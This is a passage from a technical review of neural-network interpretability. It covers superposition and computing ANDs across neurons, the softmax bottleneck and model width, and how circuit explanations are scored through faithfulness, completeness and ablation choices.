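| One linear map | All | Nearly k² (k² log m is enough) | Garg and colleagues |
| One linear map | A given set, with high probability | k log m | Vompa |
| Sparse optimisation | All | k log(m/k) | Garg and colleagues, citing earlier work |

In one step, a neuron in the next layer can recover only what the simpler decoders can. A researcher studying the layer can use sparse optimisation, which may recover combinations of features that the next layer would decode incorrectly. But sparse optimisation requires the feature directions, which the researcher can look up in a toy model but usually doesn't know for a trained language model.

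### Storing features and computing new ones

So far the layer has only stored features it received. A network also has to compute new features from them, which requires much more width.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each feature in a list. Computing one absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, since |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f). When features were rarely active, the trained network used fewer than two neurons per feature because features shared neurons. As a result, an active feature could also raise the output for an unrelated one. In the cases they traced, another neuron lowered that output by at least as much, and a final ReLU set any negative result to zero.

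Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, worked out how many neurons a network needs to compute new features in general. Their main example is a list of ANDs. The network receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to compute m′ outputs, each of which is 1 exactly when two particular inputs are both 1. The pairs assigned to the outputs vary from task to task, and the same architecture handles each task with different weights.

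The argument for a lower bound counts tasks. A different list of pairs is a different function, so it needs different weights. For any fixed set of m′ pairs there are m′! ways to assign them to the outputs. The weights must be able to take at least that many different settings, and writing down one setting takes at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is of the order of m′ log m′. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs of the order of m′ log m′ weights. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights, so if the number of layers is also fixed, then n² must be of the order of m′ log m′ or greater, and n must be at least of the order of

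√(m′ log m′).

For a million ANDs, log₂(m′!) is about 18.5 million bits. With 8 bits per weight and a single square matrix of weights, storing that many bits takes at least 1,520 neurons.

Part of this comes from the order of the outputs, which is arguably arbitrary. Adler and Shavit also give a bound for networks that can output the required ANDs in any order. With 10,000 inputs, there are about 50 million possible pairs, and choosing a million of them takes at least 5.6 million bits. The same calculation then gives a bound of 840 neurons. A bound of the same order as the original also holds if the network may make some mistakes.

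Storing the answers takes far fewer neurons than computing them. If only a fixed number of the m′ outputs are ever 1 at the same time, a layer can store them along nearly perpendicular directions in on the order of log m′ dimensions. Storing them also takes much less information. Recording which two of a million outputs are 1 takes about 39 bits, while the weights that compute the outputs have to specify which pair of inputs each of the million depends on. A layer of width n can store a number of features that grows exponentially with n, but for tasks of this kind it can compute only on the order of n²/log n features.

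Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit. It uses on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons and makes no mistakes when at most two inputs are active. It keeps both inputs and outputs in superposition, so many such networks can be chained without errors building up. In practical problems, most inputs affect only a few outputs. For these inputs, the construction gives each output a small group of neurons and sends both of that output's inputs to the group. Inputs that affect many outputs need other methods. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by a factor on the order of k·2ᵏ·log m.

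The lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every list of ANDs in the family. A trained network computes only one function, which may have enough structure to need far fewer weights. Converting the bound on weights into a bound on neurons also depends on fixing the depth and precision, because a deeper network has more weights for the same width and a more precise weight holds more bits.

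### One AND spread over many neurons

For example, the bound doesn't apply to the function that computes the AND of every pair of inputs at once. It includes m(m − 1)/2 ANDs, but there is only one such function, so the weights don't need to record which pairs to use. The obvious network uses one neuron for each pair, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), like the second neuron of the exclusive-or network. With 1,000 inputs, this takes 499,500 neurons.

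*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a much smaller network. Each neuron receives a random selection of the inputs, all with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of its inputs are 1. To read the AND of inputs A and B, one averages the activations of the neurons that receive both.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron receives each input with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons then receive both A and B. If A and B are both 1, all of these neurons are active and their average is 1. If A and some other input C are 1, only the neurons that also receive C are active, about a tenth of them, so the average is about 0.1. If two other inputs are 1 instead, the average is about 0.01. As long as no more than two inputs are active, comparing the average with one half almost certainly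 gives the right answer for all 499,500 pairs. If A, B and C are all 1, the average for A and B rises to about 1.1. Every further active input adds more interference, so the method depends on few inputs being active together.

Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of active inputs, the number of neurons has to grow only as a power of log m. This is a statement about very large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that the power in question, log₂ m to the eighth, is already about 25 billion for a million inputs. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the neurons have to work from imperfect readings of them, and the theorem in the paper gives a width of the order of √m, up to logarithmic factors. (The abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3).)

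They also show that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights already makes all the ANDs readable in a similar way. Training starts from random weights, so this makes it seem more likely to find such solutions. But it also means that being able to read an AND from a layer is not evidence that training put it there or that later layers use it.

Some small trained networks compute ANDs in this spread-out way. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks on logical formulas such as "x₃ and x₆, or x₂ and x₄, or x₇ and x₉". In their scheme, both inputs of an AND have positive weights into the same few neurons, and each of these neurons computes the AND separately. Different ANDs use different but overlapping groups of neurons. They looked only at which weights were positive, negative or zero, and found many more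 of these groups than chance would produce and could fully explain how several of the networks worked. The network's accuracy broke down when a formula became too long for the groups to fit into the layer.

Other experiments show that this outcome depends on the training objective. In the first of a series described by Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to compute ReLU(fᵢ) for 100 features. The network had a lower error than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and Braun and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the training target included a small linear term. Without that term, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a similar network on the target without the linear term. With the usual squared error, it handled half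 of the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100 approximately, using 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and 10 to 12 features for each neuron. The computation of one feature can therefore be spread over several neurons, but it does not have to be, even when there are twice as many features as neurons.

### What a single neuron's value leaves open

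This kind of sharing limits how well individual neurons can explain a layer. In the network with 10,000 neurons, each neuron receives about 100 inputs and so contributes to the readings for about 4,950 pairs. If its activation is 1, any of those pairs could be the cause. We can identify the right pair from the activations of the whole layer, because only that pair has a reading near 1.

Ablating single neurons would not reveal much either. Setting one neuron to zero lowers the reading for each of its pairs by about 1%, so no AND depends noticeably on it, though it contributes to thousands. An experimenter who ablated neurons one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered.

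A short explanation of one AND is still possible. Suppose someone reads "A and B" by averaging only some of the 100 neurons that receive both inputs, and counts an average of one half or more as true. When A and B are both 1, the answer is right no matter how few neurons are read. The answer can be wrong when A is 1, B is 0 and a third input is 1. The table gives the expected number of third inputs, out of 998, that cause a wrong answer.

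| Neurons used | Third inputs that cause a mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 100 |
| 3 | about 28 |
| 10 | 1 or 2 |
| 100 | practically none |

Ten neurons out of 10,000 give a nearly correct account of this AND. Leaving out the other 90 loses little accuracy because all 100 do the same job. But this account covers only one of 499,500 ANDs, and an account of all of them would have to include most of the layer. Many neurons share the work behind each AND in this network, so the second premise is true. It doesn't follow that a single AND has no short, faithful explanation, unless the explanation has to be right for every possible third input.

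Interference in the weights makes it harder to extend an explanation of one input to all inputs. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines this interference, which consists of connections between features that arise only because the features share dimensions. On any one input, most features are inactive, so most of these connections have no effect and a researcher can leave them out. An explanation that covers every input has to separate them from the useful connections. Olah and colleagues see this as a central obstacle to explaining a model more broadly than one example at a time.

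## How much width a model of text needs

A deep enough network can approximate any continuous function with fairly narrow layers, so the first premise fails for functions in general. But the last step of a language model turns the residual stream into a prediction, and the width of that stream limits which predictions the model can make, however many blocks come before it.

### The softmax bottleneck

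A language model predicts the next token from the text so far, which researchers call the context. After the last block and a final rescaling, the residual stream gives a vector h with d entries. The model also has a vector w of the same width for every token in its vocabulary. The dot product w·h is the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

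P(token x) = exp(wₓ·h)/Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(w·h) over all tokens. This last layer is the output head. In Llama 3.1 8B, d is 4,096 and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, worked out what such a head cannot represent. Imagine a matrix A with one row for each context and one column for each token, containing the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities. Its rank is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by adding multiples. The model's own version of this matrix has the entries

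log P(token x) = wₓ·h − log Z.

The logits wₓ·h form the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows, so their rank is at most d. Subtracting log Z changes all the entries in a row by the same amount, which raises the rank by at most one. The model's matrix therefore has a rank of at most d + 1. If

d < rank(A) − 1,

the model must give wrong probabilities in at least one context, no matter how good its other layers are. This limit is the softmax bottleneck. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, trace it to the exponential function. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so the log-probabilities are the logits plus a constant and stay in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions.

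For example, let d = 1 and give three tokens A, B and C the vectors −1, 0 and 1, with no bias. Their logits are −h, 0 and h.

| h | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

B can never be the single most likely token. Its probability reaches one third only when h = 0, where all three tokens tie.

Suppose a language has three contexts, each favouring a different token with probability 0.8 and giving the other two 0.1 each. The matrix A then has rank 3, so the head needs at least two dimensions. Two are enough, because the token vectors can lie 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, with h pointing towards the favoured token with a length of 1.39. The logits are then 1.39, −0.69 and −0.69, which give probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

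With more tokens on the circle, any of them can still be made the most likely, because the token that h points towards always has the largest dot product with h. But the head can no longer set the other probabilities independently. For example, twelve tokens might be placed like the hours on a clock, with a context in which the token at 12 should have a probability of 0.8 and the other eleven about 0.018 each. A vector h of length 15.5 pointing at 12 gives that token the right probability, but it gives the tokens at 11 and 1 almost 0.1 each and the remaining nine less than 0.001 in total. No h can make the tokens at 12 and 6 the two most likely, because their logits always have opposite signs. If each of the twelve tokens has a context like this one, matching every probability exactly in all twelve contexts requires eleven dimensions, although two are enough to get the most likely token and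 its probability right.

### Exact and approximate rank

Whether the bottleneck affects real models depends on the rank of A for natural language, which nobody knows. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that it is high and say that this would be difficult to prove, if it is possible at all. One of their reasons is that predictions depend on context in subtle ways. For example, "Korea" often follows "north" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They also point out that if the rank were low, every prediction could be written as a weighted sum of a few hundred basic patterns, and that linguistics offers no obvious candidates for such patterns. Language models of the time had widths in the hundreds, while the rank could be as high as the vocabulary size, about 100,000.

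Their remedy was a mixture of softmaxes, which computes several softmax distributions from different vectors and averages them. The logarithm of this average is not a linear function of the vectors, so the limit on the rank disappears. A model that guesses uniformly among k tokens has a perplexity of k, so lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a small standard dataset, the mixture lowered a strong model's perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. This shows that a more flexible head helped a small model on a small dataset, but it doesn't measure the rank of language.

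In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) estimated more directly how many dimensions are needed. They counted which tokens follow each sequence of four tokens in several datasets and arranged the probabilities in a matrix. A low-rank matrix with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions could halve the approximation error, but the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. Their matrix contains probabilities rather than logarithms, so these numbers can't be used directly in the formula for the bottleneck, but they suggest that a close match takes several times more dimensions than a rough one.

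More recent evidence suggests that a model of text can do well with a moderate width. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so Izzo could count which tokens actually followed a given context. A model that could represent any function would reach its lowest training loss by reproducing these frequencies. Izzo fitted a vector for every token and a separate vector for each of about 84,000 contexts. Each context vector had 2,560 numbers, which is the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The fitted vectors matched the frequencies far better than any Pythia model did at the end of training.

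So on this sample, the output head does not keep the models from matching the text. But Izzo could choose each vector freely in his fit, whereas a language model has to compute it from the context. He also leaves open whether so low a rank would still suffice for many more contexts, and the models made about 300 billion predictions during training. He concludes that the hypothesis of Yang and colleagues does not hold, but his result is about approximation, and a matrix of very high exact rank can still be close to one of low rank.

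The probabilities of the most likely tokens are especially easy to get right. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired accuracy, whatever the vocabulary size. The clock example works for the same reason. In theory this holds for Llama's 128,000 tokens too, but on a circle h would need a length of more than eight billion to separate the logits of neighbouring tokens by 10. A realistic head needs more dimensions. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) extend the result from one token to the m most likely. They show that even a head with random weights can set these probabilities correctly for rather large m, and they question whether the bottleneck limits large models much.

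The bottleneck applies to one token at a time, but low rank also appears over longer stretches of text. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) replaces the columns for single tokens with columns for whole continuations and finds that the models' log-probabilities still have low-dimensional structure. This finding is about the models' output, and the text they imitate may have a higher rank.

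### Narrow output heads in trained models

Godey and colleagues also tested how much rank the head of a trained model needs. They froze several pretrained models and trained new heads for them on about 150 million tokens. Each head was a product of two matrices, one with r columns and the other with r rows, which limits its rank to r. Performance got noticeably worse when r fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size.

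They connected this threshold with a problem in small models called saturation. Late in training, the loss of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters began to rise. For the 160-million-parameter model, perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 24.6 at its best checkpoint to 32.9 at the end. Around the time the loss began to rise, one direction in the head's weights came to dominate the others. In models with 160 million parameters or fewer, the final vectors h for different contexts also came to point in similar directions. The larger Pythia models had neither problem. The timing fits a bottleneck at the head, but small models also have fewer parameters and layers, so comparing them with larger models doesn't isolate the effect of width.

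In a newer experiment, Godey and Artzi varied only the rank of the head. They trained eight models of about two billion parameters from scratch on roughly 11 billion tokens. All eight had the same six transformer blocks with a residual-stream width of 4,096, but the head's rank doubled from each model to the next, from 32 up to 4,096. Every doubling lowered the loss. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after only 700 million tokens, about 16 times as fast. Even the last doubling, from 2,048 to 4,096, raised the average score on a set of benchmarks by 0.55 points. The models with lower-rank heads had up to 10% fewer parameters, but Godey and Artzi consider this too small a difference to explain the gaps in performance.

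These gains continue well past the threshold of 1,000 in the 2024 experiment. The likely reason is that the frozen models in that experiment had already learned with full-width heads, while a head that is narrow from the start also affects how the layers below it learn. At each step, training compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next to get a gradient. The gradient has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, giving the direction in which that token's logit should change. To reach the other layers, it passes back through the head, which compresses it to d numbers.

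In five families of open models, the part of the gradient that the compression discards had 95% to 99% of its total length. The discarded and surviving parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the surviving part still has about 14% to 31% of the original length. A random choice of 4,096 out of 128,000 dimensions would keep about 18%, so the head does little to preserve the useful part of the gradient. Godey and Artzi found that a well-chosen set of directions could keep much more, but several attempts to improve the compression only slowed training down.

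They also trained a model of width 576 on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token. Two dimensions are enough for this task in principle, and the model learned it when the vocabulary was small. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, it failed at every learning rate they tried. As with the tent curve, training may miss an existing narrow solution. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) lists both limits of the standard head, on what it can express and on how well the layers below it can learn.

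### Loss against width

Width also matters outside the output head. A language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, and Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute much of this to the overlap between features, or superposition. They trained small networks of width d, similar to those of Elhage and colleagues, and changed one training setting to produce either little superposition or a lot.

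With little superposition, a network represents the most frequent features and drops the others, so its error is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. How fast the error falls with the width d depends on the data. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, the error falls as 1/d^0.2, and doubling the width reduces it by only 13%.

With a lot of superposition, the network represents all the features, and its squared error depends on the squared dot products between their directions. For random directions in a network of width d, the average squared dot product is 1/d, because the squares of a unit vector's components along d perpendicular axes add up to 1. Doubling the width therefore halves the error for a wide range of feature frequencies. The error falls even faster when the frequencies are very uneven.

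Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its vector in the output head as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/d. They also fitted the loss with the formula

loss = C/d^a + constant,

where the constant depends on the model family and the test data. It includes the uncertainty of text itself, which no model can remove. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that their theory predicts. At that exponent, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width. Removing 90% of it takes about 12.6 times the width.

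The fit is good evidence that the loss of these models falls in a regular way as they become wider, but weaker evidence for the proposed cause. Shi and colleagues object that the overlap measurements support a particular interpretation of the output head, while the loss depends on the whole network. A model also has features other than its tokens, and nobody has measured the overlaps of all of them. A more direct test would be to change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

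In the open models, wider networks usually also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from the processing in those layers. They suggest that this part may fall at a similar rate, in which case the fitted exponent would be near 1 even if width explained only half of the improvement. They also expect depth to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exponent for loss against training time, but only in a toy model.

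If the explanation by overlap is right, a wider model does better because its features interfere less, but most of them still share dimensions, which makes individual neurons hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues even propose encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones.

### Width against depth at a fixed size

For a fixed number of parameters, extra width comes at the expense of depth. The parameter count of a transformer grows roughly in proportion to

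depth × (residual-stream width)²,

provided that the MLP width is a fixed multiple of the residual-stream width. Doubling both widths while keeping the same size means using a quarter of the layers.

In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of 152 shapes at twelve sizes, from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. They adjusted the MLP width to match the parameter counts within each size. At the larger sizes, the shape with the lowest validation loss became steadily deeper.

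| Parameters | Depth of the best shape |
|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 6 |
| 10 million | 20 |
| 15 and 20 million | 24 |
| 30 million | 32 |
| 50 million | 40 |

In a curve fitted to all the shapes, the best depth grows as P^0.46 and the best width as about P^0.27, where P is the number of parameters. A model with 100 times as many parameters should therefore be about eight times as deep but only 3.5 times as wide. The fit is approximate. At 50 million parameters it gives a depth of 32 layers, while the best shape in the experiment had 40.

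These models are small, and the best balance of width and depth may be different in large ones. Sun and colleagues used a single source of text and did not equalise the amount of computation or tune the training separately for each depth. Their models also predict single bytes, of which there are only 256, so a residual-stream width of 255 is enough to represent every possible distribution exactly. Width therefore constrains the output head much less than it would with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The experiment mostly shows how much width helps the rest of the network, and in the best models more of the extra parameters went to depth.

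A narrower model with the same number of parameters is not easier to understand neuron by neuron. The number of weights in each MLP neuron is proportional to the width of the residual stream, so the narrower model has more neurons with fewer weights each. For example, halving the residual-stream and MLP widths and quadrupling the depth keeps the parameter count roughly the same but doubles the number of neurons.

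For language, then, the first premise holds as a claim about efficiency, because extra width lowers the loss and a narrow output head slows training considerably. But nobody has shown that good predictions need the very high rank that an exact match might require, and additional parameters are often best used to add depth.

### How much of the width one prediction uses

All of this evidence concerns averages over large amounts of text. A single prediction may depend on far fewer dimensions. In a model with a standard output head, the relative probability of two tokens x and y is

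log(P(x)/P(y)) = (wₓ − w_y)·h,

because log Z cancels. To decide between "are" and "is" after "The parents", only the component of h along one direction matters, although h has 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B. The relative probabilities of ten candidate tokens depend on at most nine directions. Other contexts have other candidates, and their directions differ, so a model can need its whole width for all texts together and still use little of it for any one choice.

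This calculation applies only to the final vector. As in the exclusive-or network, knowing which direction carries the answer doesn't explain how the network computed that answer. The component of h along that direction depends on what the attention and MLP parts of all 32 blocks added to the residual stream, and anywhere from a few neurons to many thousands could have contributed.

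## How to measure what a short explanation loses

To find out how many neurons matter for a prediction, researchers ablate some of them and compare the new output with the original. This comparison measures how much an explanation loses, but to judge the explanation, researchers also need to measure how much simpler it is than the network.

### Mismatch plus complexity

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, put both sides of this trade into one formula. Their method, LIME, explains a single prediction of a classifier f. It makes altered copies of the input, runs f on them and fits a simple model g to the results by minimising

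L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

L is the mismatch between f and g, the sum of their squared differences over the altered copies, weighted by π so that copies closer to the original input count more. Ω is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. For text, Ribeiro and his co-authors made Ω infinite for explanations with more than K words, so LIME looks for the best explanation within that limit.

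Short explanations of this kind can be useful. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

The mismatch L depends on how π weights the inputs. For the exclusive-or network, the explanation "this network adds its inputs" has a squared error of 4 on the input 11 and 0 on the others. If the weights add up to 1 and 11 has a weight of 0.01, then L = 0.04. Someone explaining the prediction on 11 itself might give that input a weight of 0.5, which makes L = 2. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for a good match near one input. They say, without proving it, that complete faithfulness is often impossible without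 a complete description of the model, which is close to the conclusion of the four-premise argument.

L also compares only outputs, so LIME would explain the two exclusive-or networks the same way, although their neurons do different jobs. Telling them apart requires changing something inside the network.

### Faithfulness and completeness

For a circuit C inside a model M, researchers usually choose a number m that measures the behaviour, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". They then compute m four times:

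- m(M), for the intact model
- m(C), after ablating everything outside the circuit
- m(C̄), after ablating the circuit and keeping the rest
- m(∅), after ablating everything.

Arora and colleagues average each of these over a dataset and combine them into two scores:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower score means a more complete circuit.

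Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 0 for the fully ablated model and 3.6 for the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9. If removing the circuit leaves a logit difference of 0.5, completeness is 0.5/4 = 0.125. When the contributions of the circuit and the rest of the model are additive, the two scores sum to 1. Here they sum to 1.025, so the circuit and the rest overlap slightly in what they do.

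Redundancy makes this overlap much larger. Suppose either of two neurons can produce the full logit difference of 4 by itself. Keeping only one neuron gives 4, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. Removing that neuron also leaves 4, because the other still produces the full difference, so its completeness is 1, the worst possible score. The table compares this case with one where the model needs both neurons and one where it adds equal contributions from each.

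| How the two neurons combine | Neurons in the circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices (OR) | One | 1 | 1 |
| Both needed (AND) | One | 0 | 0 |
| Contributions add | One | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any of these | Both | 1 | 0 |

Neither faithfulness nor completeness is enough by itself. In the AND case, a single neuron has an ideal completeness of 0, although it can't produce any of the behaviour alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains every connection of each AND but only one connection of each OR, while the smallest circuit with the best completeness contains every connection of each OR but only one of each AND.

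*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the OR case to show that more than one circuit may be equally faithful. Either neuron alone matches the model's output perfectly, and so do both together. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between the two neurons. Switching off one neuron at a time breaks the tie. The full model behaves as before when its first neuron is off, but an explanation that names only this neuron predicts that the behaviour will disappear.

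The original definition of completeness has such interventions built in. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) is the source of the best-known language-model circuit. According to *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), it defines completeness by removing the same set of units K from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the results:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

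where F is the performance measure. The difference has to be small for every possible K inside the circuit. The one-neuron account of the OR fails, because removing that neuron leaves 0 in the circuit and 4 in the model. But a circuit of 26 units has about 67 million such subsets, so a test of all of them is rarely practical.

*Interpretability in the Wild* also requires circuits to be minimal, meaning that for every unit in the circuit, there is some set K of other units whose removal makes that unit important. Both neurons of the OR meet this requirement because each becomes essential once the other is removed.

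### What replaces an ablated unit

All of these scores depend on the value given to an ablated unit. Researchers can set the unit to zero (zero ablation), set it to its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or copy its activation from a run on a different input (resample ablation).

A neuron might have an activation of 5 on every input. Zero ablation removes its contribution, but mean ablation leaves it unchanged. Mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the dataset (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). Constant information stays in place and does not count towards the size of the circuit.

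The effect appears in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program, so its algorithm is known. The model computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they used resample ablation or an approximation to it, while the reference answer assumed zero ablation. When the reference answer was based on resample ablation and each method worked on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

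The choice also matters in trained models. *Interpretability in the Wild* studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Its circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parallel units of a transformer's attention layers. The circuit's original score was 87% of the full model's logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Miller and colleagues changed the details of the test one at a time. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one setting to a median well above 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered it. The score also changed with the order of the names in the sentence and with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

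The percentage of the logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we divide before or after combining the prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total of 4 by the model's total of 4.5 gives 89%. Dividing separately for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. On some real prompts, the percentage is in the tens of thousands.

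Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the same 26 heads with three kinds of replacement value. They also counted how often the circuit repeated the model's mistakes.

| Replacement value | Faithfulness | Model's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 15.2% |
| Resampled | 0.644 | 40.6% |
| Learned to match the full model | 0.906 | 10.0% |

Mean ablation gives the circuit its best faithfulness score, while resampling makes it best at reproducing errors.

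Ablating the rest of a network can make a circuit look better than it is, for instance when the ablated units push against the right answer. GPT-2 small has heads of this kind, which lower the logits of names that other heads raise. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the behaviour, and one of 189 heads outperformed the intact model, giving a faithfulness above 1. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation by arguing that it should rarely flatter a circuit, because unusual activations should harm a model's performance much more often than they help. It also checks that ablating the supposedly relevant parts destroys performance.

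Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism for deciding that the next word is a name, while mean ablation suits those who take that decision for granted and study only how the model chooses between the two names. A faithfulness score is therefore clear only when the ablation used to compute it is specified.

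### Which outputs and which inputs

The logit difference ignores anything that affects both candidates equally. Suppose that the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.70, "John" 0.10 and all other tokens 0.20, while the circuit gives them 0.07, 0.01 and 0.92. "Mary" is seven times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1, although it would usually output some other word. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities p and the circuit's probabilities q,

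Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example, it is at least 1.5.

An average over inputs can also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's mistakes. On 26,000 test prompts, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name 225 times, and the 26-head circuit reproduced only 14.2% of these errors. Since there were only two candidates, the circuit chose the right name in the other 193 or so cases. These cases are just 0.7% of the prompts, so they hardly affect an average, but they mean that the circuit explains little about why the model makes mistakes.

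Zhang and colleagues then added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the circuit. The larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, and its agreement on prompts the model got right fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Part of the original gap arises because errors are often close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. But in this task, the circuit still did worse on errors than on equally close correct answers.

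An explanation's score also depends on the kind of prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that one automatically found circuit for the name task scored 0.07 on prompts with two people and −0.62 on prompts with three. The circuit was poor even on the two-person prompts, but the score on one set of prompts is a poor guide to the score on another. Explanations can do even worse on inputs unlike any in the training data.

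A circuit can also pass these tests without explaining its particular task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks across six tasks. With one discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits mostly shared the same MLP blocks, which the model may need for almost everything. Circuits made of individual neurons were more task-specific but varied greatly between inputs.

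### Six levels of claim

These evaluations still have no agreed standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework with five dimensions. Shi and colleagues instead sort claims about features into six levels of strength. The examples in the table apply these levels to the feature "the subject is plural".

| Level | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
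| 1. Representation | The layer contains information about the feature | Some decoder guesses the subject's number better with the layer than without it |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder reads the feature accurately | A linear decoder reaches an R² of 0.95 |
| 3. Identification | Researchers have found the feature's own direction | The estimated direction is the one that the layer uses |
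| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activations without changing behaviour | The model still chooses "are" |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Removing it turns "are" into "is" through the neurons that the account names |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to | It predicts what happens when two of these neurons go off together |

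Evidence for one level often does not support another. In the wide random layer described by Hänni and colleagues, a decoder can read every AND (level 2) even if no later layer uses any of them (level 5). Shi and colleagues also warn that a substitute can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation.

The levels concern features, but they also help interpret circuit scores. High faithfulness resembles level 4, because the circuit can replace the model on the test inputs. The one-neuron account of the OR reaches level 4 but fails at level 6, because its prediction for switching off that neuron is wrong. Testing whether a circuit reproduces errors that were not used to find it is closer to level 6, though Zhang and colleagues consider passing even this test necessary but not sufficient.

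### Counting units and following an explanation

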